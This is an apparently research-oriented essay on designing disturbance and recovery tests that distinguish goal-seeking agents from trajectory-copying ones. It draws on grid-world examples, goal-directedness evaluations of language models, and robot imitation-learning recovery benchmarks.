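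The length of a task doesn't determine how far ahead a system's goals extend. Shah's essay describes a hypothetical AI that receives instructions from a person every morning and plans only until the evening. It could contribute to a project lasting years without having any goal that extends past the day, although Shah warns that powerful planning over even a single day might be dangerous.

The essay also argued that reinforcement learning usually takes place in episodes, each with its own reward, so we should expect the resulting agents to care only about the current episode. A reader objected that a system that had learned to value something might still value it in later episodes. Shah answered that training would probably select against this, because an agent that spent an episode gathering money for the future would earn no reward in that episode. This reasoning works only if the longer-term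 goal reduces the agent's reward during training. An agent that cared about later episodes but saw no way to influence them would behave just like one that cared only about the current episode, and both could respond to a push in the same way.

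## How to design a recovery test that separates the two explanations

Pushing an agent off its path is informative only if outcome-seeking and trajectory reproduction predict different responses. They often predict the same response once a clone has trained on corrections. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should evaluate AI agents by disturbing them and interpreting their behavior, as well as by scoring their results. For a clone, this means choosing disturbances it couldn't recover from by copying alone and ruling out other reasons for success or failure.

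### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the corridor is again ten cells long, with the door at its east end and a gap below the fifth cell that opens onto a large room. One agent seeks the door. A second reproduces demonstrations that run straight down the corridor. A third also reproduces its demonstrations, but these include corrections from the row of cells just below the corridor. Before the test, the experimenter opens a second gap below the ninth cell.

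| Change during the run | Outcome-seeking | Plain reproduction | Reproduction with copied corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push into the row with recorded corrections | Reaches the door | Drifts | Returns to the corridor and reaches the door |
| Push deeper into the room | Reaches the door | Drifts | Usually drifts, but returns if a correction happens to carry over |
| Barrier at the corridor's seventh cell | Goes around through the room | Pushes against the barrier | Pushes against the barrier |
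| Push into the room, with the barrier in place | Uses the second gap | Drifts | At best returns by the first gap and gets stuck at the barrier |
| Door moves to the room's south wall | Goes to the new place | Goes to the old place | Goes to the old place |
| Door stops mattering | Stops going there, if it can register the change | Carries on | Carries on |

These predictions assume that the agent can see the whole grid and has the skill to act on what it sees. Even then, as with the devaluation test, the last row is informative only if the agent stops going to the door.

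### Going back and going around

From two rows below the fifth cell, both gaps lead to the end of the corridor in seven steps. An agent that chooses the first gap may be taking a shortest route to the door or returning to the path it knows. The barrier at the seventh cell removes this ambiguity because only the second gap now leads to the door.

An agent trying to reach the door might still enter the corridor first if it can't see the barrier, then turn around. The experimenter should therefore let the run continue and record separately whether the agent rejoined the demonstrated path and whether it reached the door.

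*Resilience for Goal-Based Agents*, by Leaf, Adams and colleagues, makes a similar distinction in engineering. Many measures of resilience track how fast a system returns to its normal state. This suits a machine that has to hold a steady speed, but not one that has to reach a destination. In the paper's example, a boulder blocks a delivery vehicle's road home. The vehicle leaves the road, drops its empty containers to climb a slope, and lets air out of its tires to cross sand. It gets home without ever returning to its earlier condition, so a measure based on distance from the planned route would count the trip as a failure.

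### Four controls

**Recovery from the disturbed state must be possible.** On a small grid, a search program can check whether a route to the door remains and whether the agent has enough time to follow it. On a physical task, an expert can try to recover from the same state. Leaf and colleagues tested navigation programs in a simulated maze with two exits, each of which could be blocked, and a door that could open to provide another way out. One of the eight combinations left no way out, so they excluded it from their averages.

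**The solution must be absent from the training data.** An unfamiliar camera image is not enough, as He, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*. They trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, then moved the cup, added distracting objects, and replaced one of the camera views with pictures of a cat and a dog. In every case, the policy produced almost exactly one of its training sequences. They measured this with a similarity score,

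S = 1 − (distance to the nearest training sequence) / (distance between the two nearest training sequences)

A score of 1 means exact replay, and 0.5 means the policy produced a sequence halfway between two it had seen.

He and colleagues also built a policy that is explicitly a lookup table. It finds the stored observation most like the current one and replays the actions that followed. With the cup in its training positions, this policy succeeded as often as the diffusion policy. An experimenter can use a similar table as a baseline by testing it on every planned disturbance first. If the table recovers from a disturbance, recovering from it doesn't require seeking an outcome. He and colleagues tested only small datasets, and they expect that policies trained on much more data may generalize instead of replaying.

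**The agent must have the abilities the test requires.** One of Leaf and colleagues' programs planned the shortest route to an exit but could store only ten steps. It escaped in six of the seven solvable combinations and failed when both exits were blocked and the door was open. A second program, which explored and kept track of intersections, always escaped within 31 moves. The first program was looking for an exit the whole time, but failed because of its memory and search method.

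It is better to test separately whether the agent can tell where the door is from its starting cell and whether it can move in each direction on request. If the experimenter only checks whether the agent reaches the door, a failure could mean that the agent is reproducing a trajectory, which is what the experiment is testing for, rather than that it lacks either ability.

**The situation must not correct itself.** The experimenter should repeat each push with a controller that does nothing, one that acts at random, and one that continues the recorded actions while ignoring new observations. Any recovery under these controllers comes from the environment or from luck, so the agent's recoveries count only to the extent that it recovers more often than they do.

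### How much one recovery should count

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the result is under one explanation as under the other. We multiply the prior odds by this ratio to get the updated odds.

In an invented example, an outcome-seeker recovers 90% of the time in states that the training corrections cover, and a reproducer with copied corrections recovers 80% of the time. In novel states, the outcome-seeker recovers 60% of the time and the reproducer 10%. A recovery is therefore about 1.1 times as likely (90/80) for an outcome-seeker as for a reproducer in a familiar state, and 6 times as likely (60/10) in a novel one. Starting from even odds, one recovery raises the probability of outcome-seeking from 50% to 53% in a familiar state and to 86% in a novel one.

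Drift in a novel state has a likelihood ratio of 40/90, or 0.44, which lowers the probability of outcome-seeking from 50% to 31%. With these numbers, a single recovery in a novel state is stronger evidence than a single instance of drift, because outcome-seekers often drift too.

This table, also invented, uses the same numbers to show why each control is needed. In the last four rows, one control fails in half of the supposedly novel states.

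| Situation | Outcome-seeker recovers | Reproducer recovers | Ratio after recovery | Ratio after drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar states | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| Novel states, all controls hold | 60% | 10% | 6.0 | 0.44 |
| Training covered half of the states | 75% | 45% | 1.7 | 0.45 |
| Half of the states correct themselves | 80% | 55% | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| Half of the states are unrecoverable | 30% | 5% | 6.0 | 0.74 |
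| Outcome-seeker can't locate the door from half of the states | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 0.78 |

An experimenter who expects the agent to recover should worry most about leaks from the training data and self-correcting states, since these mostly weaken the evidence from recovery. One who expects drift should worry most about unrecoverable states, which weaken the evidence from drift, and missing abilities, which weaken the evidence from either result.

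Repeated trials add evidence only if they are independent. Three recoveries from unrelated novel states would give a ratio of 6 × 6 × 6, or 216. But if an agent always acts the same way in a given state, three pushes into the same cell count as only one result. Recoveries from neighboring cells may also fail to be independent, because they may all depend on a single learned rule.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) made this kind of comparison for paths on a grid with four colored balloons. Under the device explanation, the system chooses each move from its last move and the contents of the cell ahead. Under the agent explanation, it is heading for one of the balloons but makes some mistakes. A path that went straight to the magenta balloon was about 940 times more likely under the agent explanation. A path that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have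 been enough, still favored the agent explanation by nearly 100,000 to one, because that balloon was so hard to reach by reacting to nearby cells. A path that ran in circles strongly favored the device explanation.

These ratios depend on which explanations are compared. Orseau and colleagues' devices could see only one cell ahead. A device with a complete table of the grid could have produced the direct path as easily as an agent. Similarly, the ratio of 6 applies to a reproducer trained on a particular set of corrections, and it would shrink if that set were larger.

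### Comparing performance with ability

The abilities control can be turned into a score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which an agent uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did the task badly. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

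Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with a typical error of 10%. It could take any number of measurements. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used the errors from that test to simulate 10,000 attempts in which a builder made errors of the same size and then stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of those towers was the height the model would reach on average if it fully used its abilities.

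They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not eliminate the shortfall.

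In another task, the model had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height despite disturbances. At each step, there was a 20% chance that a random action would replace the model's own and a 20% chance that it would see an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness scores because they built about as well here as they did when building was the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building alone but no better than the others at the full task, a difference that would not be visible from success rates on the full task alone.

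Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence directly. A model had to stack 15 blocks, but wind knocked the tower down at a height chosen in advance. The model then learned that it could stop or start over. In one published run, a version of GPT-4 lost its tower at five blocks, reasoned that the wind might make building infeasible, and stopped. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost its tower at 11 blocks, started again and finished all 15. Apart from the Gemini models, the models ranked in the same order by average tower height as by main score.

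Rebuilding shows persistence, but not the ability to find a new route. After the tower falls, the blocks are back on the table and the original sequence of moves works again, so a system that restarted its routine would also succeed. Removing the block at the bottom of the first tower would make the task harder. Stopping is also ambiguous, since the instructions allowed it and the wind might have blown again.

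A weakness of the main score is that it relies on models trying harder on a short, simple test than on a long task. If a model were equally careless on both, its measured ability would be too low and its goal-directedness would look too high. Everitt and colleagues checked whether the length of the conversation alone caused the poor results. When they led the Gemini models through the same subtasks one by one in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation.

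### Looking inside a grid-world agent

An agent that heads the wrong way may be indifferent to the door or mistaken about where it is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart by combining changes to a grid with probes, which are small networks that learn to read information from another network's internal activity.

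The agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of the whole grid and chose one step at a time toward a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, with six wall densities and ten grids for each combination of size and density. The model attempted each of the 300 grids ten times, and a run ended if it reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest path. The share of steps on a shortest path fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% with no internal walls to 67% in mazes.

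Arghal and colleagues then reflected each grid, rotated it, transposed it, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance. A model with a fixed habit, such as always going east, would have failed, so the result is evidence against the simplest kind of trajectory reproduction. But they made the changes between runs rather than during them, and nobody checked which similar puzzles the model had seen in training.

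A second set of grids contained keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no locked door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This resembles the last row of the prediction table, with a key in place of the door, because the model mostly ignored an object that no longer mattered but the old association still affected its choices.

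The probes read the model's activity just before it began to reason and tried to identify the contents of every cell, getting about 70% right. They placed the agent and the goal less than two cells from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids. Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's wrong steps against the maps the probes had recovered, and found that on average 58% would have been right if the grid had matched those maps. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

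That figure probably overstates the case. On an open grid, two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, so a wrong step can easily match an inaccurate map by chance. The model's steps also agreed with the real grid more often than with the recovered map.

Finding information in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Another probe predicted the model's next step correctly 66% of the time from activity after the model had reasoned, compared with 25% for guessing. From activity before the reasoning, it predicted all five of the next steps correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the activity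 contained some information about a plan, though not much about its later steps.

In a recovery test, probes of the agent's internal map would be most useful after a push. If the agent drifts toward the place where its map wrongly puts the door, the drift is weak evidence against outcome-seeking. If the map is accurate and the agent still walks into a wall, that is stronger evidence against it.

### The choice of situations

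MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a more general score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For each level of success at the goal, they construct the policy that reaches that level while being otherwise as random as possible. They then find the one that best predicts the agent:

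score = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a|s) − log(1/|A|))]

Here |A| is the number of available actions, β sets how reliably the constructed policy π_β favors better actions, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A mouse that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

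The score depends on which situations the agent encounters. In the corridor, if every extra step carries a penalty, stepping east is the only best action in each of the ten cells. With four possible moves, the door rule and the east rule both get the highest possible score, 10 × ln 4, or about 13.9. The assumption that the agent wants the door predicts one rule's actions better than the other's only when the runs include pushes into the room. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations. They suggest that interventions could help separate true goals from ones that merely fit familiar behavior. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds this idea into its definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world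 differently.

A recovery test also needs an outcome that is fixed in advance and that few policies would reach by chance. It should be fixed in advance because any agent that always acts the same way in a given state gets the highest goal-directedness score for the "goal" of taking the actions it takes. If the outcome is easy to reach by accident, even an agent that pursues it perfectly gets a low score. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal in a grid with a cliff from one square to four, the best policy's score for reaching it fell.

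*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes this definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be true of a single number meant to apply to any system in any setting. A recovery test only compares two stated explanations of one agent's behavior, using disturbances chosen so that the explanations predict different responses.

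## How imitation-trained robots perform after a disturbance

In one experiment, a robot arm trained by behavior cloning had pushed a T-shaped block onto its target and was moving away when a person shifted the block. The arm turned back, pushed the block into place again, and resumed moving away. Chi, Feng and colleagues note in *Diffusion Policy* (2023) that nobody had demonstrated this behavior, and suggest that the policy may be able to produce new responses to situations it has not seen.

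### A block moved by hand

The policy had trained on 136 human demonstrations, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 undisturbed runs. The disturbances all took place in one separate episode. When a person waved a hand in front of the camera for three seconds, the arm jittered but stayed on course. When the person moved the block during the final adjustments, the arm began pushing from the opposite side. A single episode shows that these responses are possible, but not how often they happen.

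The demonstrations cover more of this behavior than the description suggests. The operator began them by pushing or tossing the block onto the table at random, so they show how to push it home from many positions. The policy also had almost no memory, since its input was only the two most recent observations, a tenth of a second apart. After the person moved the block, nothing in that input indicated that the arm had already finished pushing. The input showed a block in the wrong place, and in the demonstrations the operator responded to that by pushing. The main difference from the demonstrations was that the arm was already moving to its final position. Even the lookup table that He and colleagues built could respond like this, because it uses the latest image to pick a new stored sequence each time the last one ends.

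The same kind of policy did less well when Chi and colleagues tested it on unrolling a mat with two arms. It succeeded in 75% of 20 trials, and it usually failed because it missed the first grasp and then repeated the same movement without correcting it.

### Starting from the middle of a mistake

To compare policies fairly, an experimenter has to start them all from the same difficult situation. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this by replaying recorded actions in a simulator up to the point where a run went wrong. The policy under test then takes over with the original instruction and a full allowance of steps.

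The benchmark has 2,000 of these scenarios, half in LIBERO, which simulates household tasks for one robot arm, and half in RoboTwin, which simulates two arms. The main results come from 200 test scenarios on each platform. All the RoboTwin scenarios came from policies' own failures. Most of the LIBERO test scenarios came from runs in which random noise altered the arm's movements during the first 150 steps, and human operators created some of the others.

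The table gives success rates in percent for the six policies tested on LIBERO.

| Policy | From the normal start | From the middle of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM | 98.83 | 48.00 |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83 | 52.10 |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83 | 54.00 |
| π0.5 | 94.17 | 64.40 |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67 | 46.80 |
| π0 | 85.17 | 37.80 |

UnifoLM performed best from the normal start but was 16 points behind π0.5 at recovery. Li and colleagues suggest that π0.5 may benefit from more varied training data and from predicting the next subtask before it acts, but they did not test either factor separately. The gap between normal and recovery performance was sometimes small. On RoboTwin, π0.5 succeeded in only 34.50% of normal runs and recovered in 32.60% of scenarios.

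These recovery rates don't measure how often a policy recovers from a typical slip, because the scenarios were filtered by difficulty. Annotators discarded moments when a policy soon corrected its own mistake, which removed many of the easiest recoveries. Li and colleagues then had four policies attempt each remaining scenario five times, and kept only those with between 2 and 18 successes in the 20 attempts. Some of the remaining states are also hard for people. A human operator who took over in 50 LIBERO scenarios completed 82% of them.

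### Why policies do worst on their own failures

On RoboTwin, Li and colleagues also compared how well policies recovered from states in their own failed runs and in other policies' failed runs. Each of the four policies that produced the failures recovered from its own in only 15% to 20% of attempts. For each policy's failures, the best of the other policies recovered in 58% to 70% of attempts.

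The way the scenarios were chosen would produce a gap in recovery rates even between equally good policies, so the gap alone doesn't show that a policy is unusually bad at repairing its own mistakes. Suppose policies A and B each find half of all states easy and half hard, and recover from easy states 90% of the time and from hard ones 10% of the time. Each policy then recovers 50% of the time overall. Suppose also that which states are hard for A has no bearing on which are hard for B.

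Now collect the states from which A failed. Nine-tenths of them are hard for A, so A's success rate on a second attempt is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%

B still recovers from 50% of them. A looks far worse than B only because A's failures determined which states went into the test.

Two other choices widen the gap. The 58% to 70% range is for the best of five alternatives, picked after seeing the results; the average alternative recovered in about 45% to 57% of attempts. The screening also removed states that nearly every policy failed, so a state where the original policy kept failing stayed in the benchmark only if other policies could solve it.

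The LIBERO results are inconclusive because each source policy had only 5 to 16 scenarios. UnifoLM recovered from 72% of its own failures, better than four of the five alternatives, but that figure comes from only five scenarios.

The comparison shows that most of these states were recoverable, since at least one of the six policies succeeded at least once in every RoboTwin test scenario. A policy's failure in these scenarios is therefore evidence about the policy, though it may reflect a lack of skill as easily as a lack of any goal.

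### From trying again to clearing the way

*LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by the kind of repair they need. Its 2,178 scenarios come from policies' failed runs on 130 LIBERO tasks. An AI model located and classified each failure, and people reviewed the classifications. Each test starts from the recorded failure, with objects shifted by up to two centimeters, and the policy has 520 steps to complete the original task.

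Liu and colleagues report results for six policies in four groups of tasks. Averaging over the groups with equal weight gives these success rates:

| Repair needed | Example | Average of six policies | Lowest and highest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry the action | The gripper missed an object that has not moved | 33% | 15% and 48% |
| Adapt the action | The object has shifted and needs a different grasp | 22% | 15% and 26% |
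| Restore an object | A displaced bowl has to go back before the task can continue | 14% | 10% and 16% |
| Clear an obstruction | A bowl blocks the way to a wine bottle | 3% | 0% and 5% |

The overall decline is clear, although not every policy showed it in every group of tasks. Some individual numbers may be unreliable, because the published results for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT are identical in 7 of 16 places, possibly due to a copying error. Leaving out either policy would not change the pattern.

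Even simple retries failed about two-thirds of the time. This may be partly because half of the trials start with the gripper fully closed, which is unusual in ordinary LIBERO runs, so the robot has to open it before it can grasp anything. The scenarios also come from failures of policies similar to those tested, and choosing them this way lowers the scores here too.

Recovery became less likely as the robot executed more actions between observations. Liu and colleagues varied the number from 4 to 32, so at 20 commands a second the robot acted for 0.2 to 1.6 seconds without a new observation. Executing actions in chunks like this can limit compounding error in undisturbed runs, but *ForkCast* (2026) points out that moving an object can make a chunk already under way useless. The drop in recovery with longer chunks shows that the policies use new observations to recover. A lookup table would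 also do better with more frequent observations, so the drop doesn't show that the policies seek the outcome.

Liu and colleagues then tried teaching recovery directly. Four people recorded 3,184 successful recoveries from 413 failures, none of which appeared in the final test. Training on these recoveries and the original demonstrations raised the average recovery rate of the policy GR00T N1.5 from 17.8% to 21.2%. OpenVLA-OFT improved from 23.0% to 25.4%, based on its results in the four task groups (the paper's text gives the starting figure as 20.8%). Success from the normal start barely changed, rising from 86.5% to 87.2% for GR00T N1.5 and falling from 97.1% to 96.6% for OpenVLA-OFT.

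These gains are small given that recoveries made up 40% of the dataset's frames. However, training made only about half a pass through the combined data, so longer training might have helped more. The people also started from failures from other runs, whereas DAgger uses the current clone's own failures. Liu and colleagues used retrained policies to collect further failures, but they don't report repeated rounds of correction.

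### Which policies learned only by imitation

LIBERO-Recover is a fairly clean test of behavior cloning because all six policies learned robot control from the same 6,193 LIBERO demonstrations, and none received a reward for completing a task. They learned with an imitation loss and a smaller secondary objective that preserved their ability to connect images with language. Their image and language components came from pretrained models, but Liu and colleagues describe the robot demonstrations as mainly successful runs from standard starting positions.

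RoboRecover's results are weaker evidence about what imitation alone produces, because Li and colleagues used publicly available policies and do not give the full training history of each one. Some are vision-language-action models, which are usually trained by imitation, according to *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026). Others, such as Fast-WAM, are world action models, which predict future images as well as actions. These can also learn by imitation, as in *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (2026). RoboRecover's policies therefore probably learned mostly from demonstrations.

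### Steering toward an imagined milestone

A robot that recovers may be relying on something outside the cloned policy. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Familiar Future*, start with a policy called UD-VLA, which generates a picture of the near future along with its next actions. They leave this policy unchanged and add a recovery procedure around it:

1. Before the robot moves, the policy imagines a series of 12 pictures of the task going well, generating each picture from the one before.
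2. After a disturbance, a separate selector scores up to five of these milestones, from one slightly behind the current stage to one well ahead of it.
3. The policy uses the highest-scoring milestone as a fixed target, while still choosing its actions from the real camera images.

Shin and colleagues disturbed simulated LIBERO runs by moving the gripper, moving an object or laying an object on its side, usually around the moment of grasping. UD-VLA alone completed 56.3% of the tasks. With a selected milestone, it completed 74.0% when the system was given the time of the disturbance and 64.4% when the system had to detect the disturbance from the robot's movements. The full method succeeded in 61.1% of 90 trials on a real robot.

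The selector learned from trial recoveries in which the policy pursued different milestones, with each recovery labeled by whether the task eventually succeeded. The robot's information about outcomes therefore came from the selector, not the cloned policy. An observer who saw only the robot could not tell which of the two had supplied it.

UD-VLA's parameters were the same with and without the selector, so it could already produce any movement it made with a milestone. When the timing was known, the milestones reduced its failures by about 40%. In the cases where milestones prevented a failure, the policy had the necessary movements but did not produce them when it selected its own target. Shin and colleagues say the method can't supply a skill the policy lacks, or help if the policy has misinterpreted the task.

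In RoboRecover, Li and colleagues trained a separate controller on other policies' successful recoveries and let it control the robot for 30 steps before π0.5 took over again. The success rate rose from 64.4% to 71.2%. Restarting π0.5 from a point 30 steps earlier in the run instead, with no other change, raised it to 74.0%. In many of these cases, π0.5 could finish the task once the controller or the restart had put it in a more familiar situation.

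Even a change of instruction can help. The system in *VLA-Corrector* (2026) tracks the stage of the task and changes the policy's prompt when the robot needs to recover. On standard LIBERO tasks, a version with a learned checker raised the success rate from 70.9% to 80.2%.

### Copied reactions or missing skills

Outcome-seeking and trajectory reproduction both predict that a robot will often retry a missed grasp. If the object hasn't moved, the scene after the miss looks much as it did just before the grasp. A policy that chooses actions to get the object will reach for it again, and so will a policy that copies what the expert did in similar images. Successful retries therefore do little to show which explanation is right.

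They make different predictions when the demonstrations don't include the repair. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a bowl stands between the robot and a wine bottle. An agent seeking the bottle should move the bowl aside if it understands that the bowl is in the way and can move it. The policy instead repeated its usual movement toward the bottle and pushed into the bowl, even though its training had included human recoveries. This looks like the agent that keeps pressing against the barrier in the corridor.

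Lack of skill could still explain much of the decline. Repairing the scene adds steps, and each step is another chance to fail. If restoring an object were as hard as completing the task after a simple missed grasp, and the two were independent, a policy that succeeded at each 33% of the time would do both 11% of the time, close to the 14% average for restoring objects. With three such stages, the rate would be about 4%, close to the average for clearing obstructions. The declining success rates alone therefore don't show that the policies lack a goal.

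Individual failures suggest different causes. When a moka pot had fallen on its side, a policy kept approaching it with a grasp suited to an upright pot. The policy was still reaching for the right object, so it may only have lacked a suitable grasp. In another run, a robot missed a bowl and then moved its empty gripper to the plate where the bowl belonged. Going back for the bowl would have required roughly the same movement it had just attempted, so a lack of motor skill doesn't explain the failure well. The robot may have failed to detect that its gripper was empty, or it may have been reproducing the usual sequence regardless of the result.

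*Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that when testers altered the instructions for familiar LIBERO tasks, the policy's characteristic failure was to repeat the behavior it had learned for the original task. We would expect this if the policy reproduces trajectories from training, just as we would expect the corridor agent to go to where the door used to be if it does the same. But a policy that didn't understand the new instruction could fail in the same way.

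The results fit a policy that chooses among short, demonstrated behaviors based on how the scene looks. Such a policy is more flexible than the east rule because it can push a block back or retry a grasp, but it would have trouble with a repair that is useful only as preparation for a later step. Failures like the empty gripper are moderate evidence against outcome-seeking because the needed movement was familiar. Failures involving obstructions are weaker evidence because the policies may not have learned how to clear the way.

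Many LIBERO tasks already involve moving bowls, so an experimenter could test the policy's ability directly by restoring the scene with the blocked wine bottle and instructing the policy to move the bowl aside. If it can do this but leaves the bowl in place when told to fetch the bottle, a missing motor skill cannot explain the failure.

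## Cloned and reward-trained policies under the same disturbance

The robots in the recovery benchmarks learned mostly by copying demonstrations, so their failures don't show whether a reward would have taught them to recover. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained one version of a model on demonstrations and another with a reward, then tested both under the same disturbances. The reward-trained version recovered far more often. But it had also practiced in many more kinds of situation, so either the reward or the broader practice could explain the difference.

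### One model, two kinds of training

The model was OpenVLA, which builds on a language model with 7 billion parameters. It chooses each movement from the current camera image and the instruction, with no memory of earlier images. Its task was to pick up an object with a simulated arm and put it on a plate. The object, the table surface and the positions varied from run to run, but the arm always started in the same pose. The original model did poorly in this simulator, so Liu and colleagues first trained it on 140 demonstrations.

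The demonstrations for cloning came from a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm. Liu and colleagues trained clones on a few hundred to 64,000 demonstrations. Success leveled off at about 16,000, so they used the clone trained on that many for the comparison.

For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy attempts the task many times, while an added part of the network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each state. An action's advantage, A, is roughly how much better things went after it than the critic expected. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. To keep each update small, it maximizes the average of

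min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A)

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" limits ρ to the given range. If c is 0.2, for example, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before brings no further benefit in that update. The policy earned 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it on the plate.

The amount of data does not explain the results that follow. The 16,000 demonstrations contain roughly 300,000 steps, and PPO began to outperform the clone on unfamiliar objects and tables after about 400,000 steps of training. Training the clone on four times as many demonstrations did not improve its performance.

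### After the object moves

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three random seeds.

| Test | Cloned | Reward-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| Unfamiliar table | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Unfamiliar object | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| Object and plate outside their usual area | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| New starting pose for the arm | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| Object moved during the run | 28.6 | 74.5 |

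With an unfamiliar table, both policies kept about 90% of their normal success rate. When the object jumped to a random new position at the fifth step, the reward-trained policy kept 79% of its normal rate and the cloned policy kept 37%.

Liu and colleagues also show individual runs. The reward-trained policy recovered from failed grasps and went after an object that had moved, whereas the clone "marches on in spite of position errors". In another run, the clone kept trying to grasp an unfamiliar object it was already holding and never lifted it.

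The clone was less rigid than these examples make it look. It grasped the moved object in 57.3% of runs, which would have been almost impossible if it had just continued its original reach. But it placed the object in only half of those runs, compared with 84% for the reward-trained policy.

Moving the object hurt the clone's performance about as much as changing the arm's starting pose, possibly because the clone has no memory. After the object moves, the clone's input shows only an object on the table and an arm that has already started toward a different spot. The clone has learned to reach for objects in many positions, but only with the arm on the planner's usual path to them. It may therefore have done worse because its arm was in an unfamiliar position rather than because the plan had to change.

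### Unequal practice

The clone's demonstrations came from a motion planner that moved smoothly to the object and then to the plate. Liu and colleagues think the clone failed to correct its errors because the demonstrations never included any. During PPO, the reward-trained policy practiced acting in the situations that followed missed grasps. When Liu and colleagues plotted the arm's movements, those of the reward-trained policy covered a wider area and a greater range of gripper angles, while the clone's clustered along the planner's paths. They suggest that this wider coverage was key to the difference in recovery.

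If so, the disturbances were not equally unfamiliar to the two policies. PPO's runs always began in the standard pose, but its exploration took the arm into many others, some of which may have resembled the "new" starting poses in the test. The clone's data contained nothing close to those starting poses. The comparison therefore fails one of the controls for a recovery test, because the reward-trained policy may have encountered the solution during training.

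The two versions differed in what they trained on and in what training asked of them:

| Training signal | States from the planner's runs | States from PPO's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the planner's action | Liu and colleagues' clone | Not tested |
| Earn reward | Not tested | Liu and colleagues' PPO policy |

Running the untested combination in the top row would distinguish between the explanations. An experimenter could save every simulator state that PPO visits during training, including those that follow a missed grasp, and have the motion planner compute the right action for each one. The experimenter would then train a new clone on these labels, starting from the same warmed-up model, and test it under the same disturbances. If the clone recovered about as often as the PPO policy, coverage would explain the gap. If it still continued the task without correcting its errors, the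 reward would be the better explanation, provided the clone had learned to match the planner's labels in the saved states.

The untested combination in the bottom row would be less informative, because the reward hardly distinguishes good actions from bad ones if every recorded run succeeds.

If coverage explains the reward-trained policy's recoveries, the case that the policy is outcome-seeking is weaker, because a DAgger clone can also recover by learning each correction without representing the result. If the reward explains them, the case is stronger, though the policy would still need to recover from disturbances it didn't encounter in training.

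### Imitation in the learner's own states

Some later experiments come close to the missing experiment. In *VLA-OPD*, Zhong, Yan and colleagues (2026) started with a student policy trained by cloning. The student acted in the simulator, and a teacher scored each action by how likely the teacher was to choose it. The training signal contained no reward for finishing the task. On the LIBERO household tasks, where the student started with one demonstration of each task, its average success rose from 48.9% to 87.4%, against 93.9% for the teacher. On four two-armed tasks, where students started with 1,000 demonstrations per task, average success rose from 45.2% to 71.1%, against 74.0% for the teacher.

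Training the learner to imitate the teacher in states the learner itself reached therefore closed 86% of the gap to the teacher in one set of tasks and 90% in the other. But the teacher had learned by reinforcement learning, so the learner may have picked up from its scores whatever the teacher had learned from the reward. The tests also used no added disturbances.

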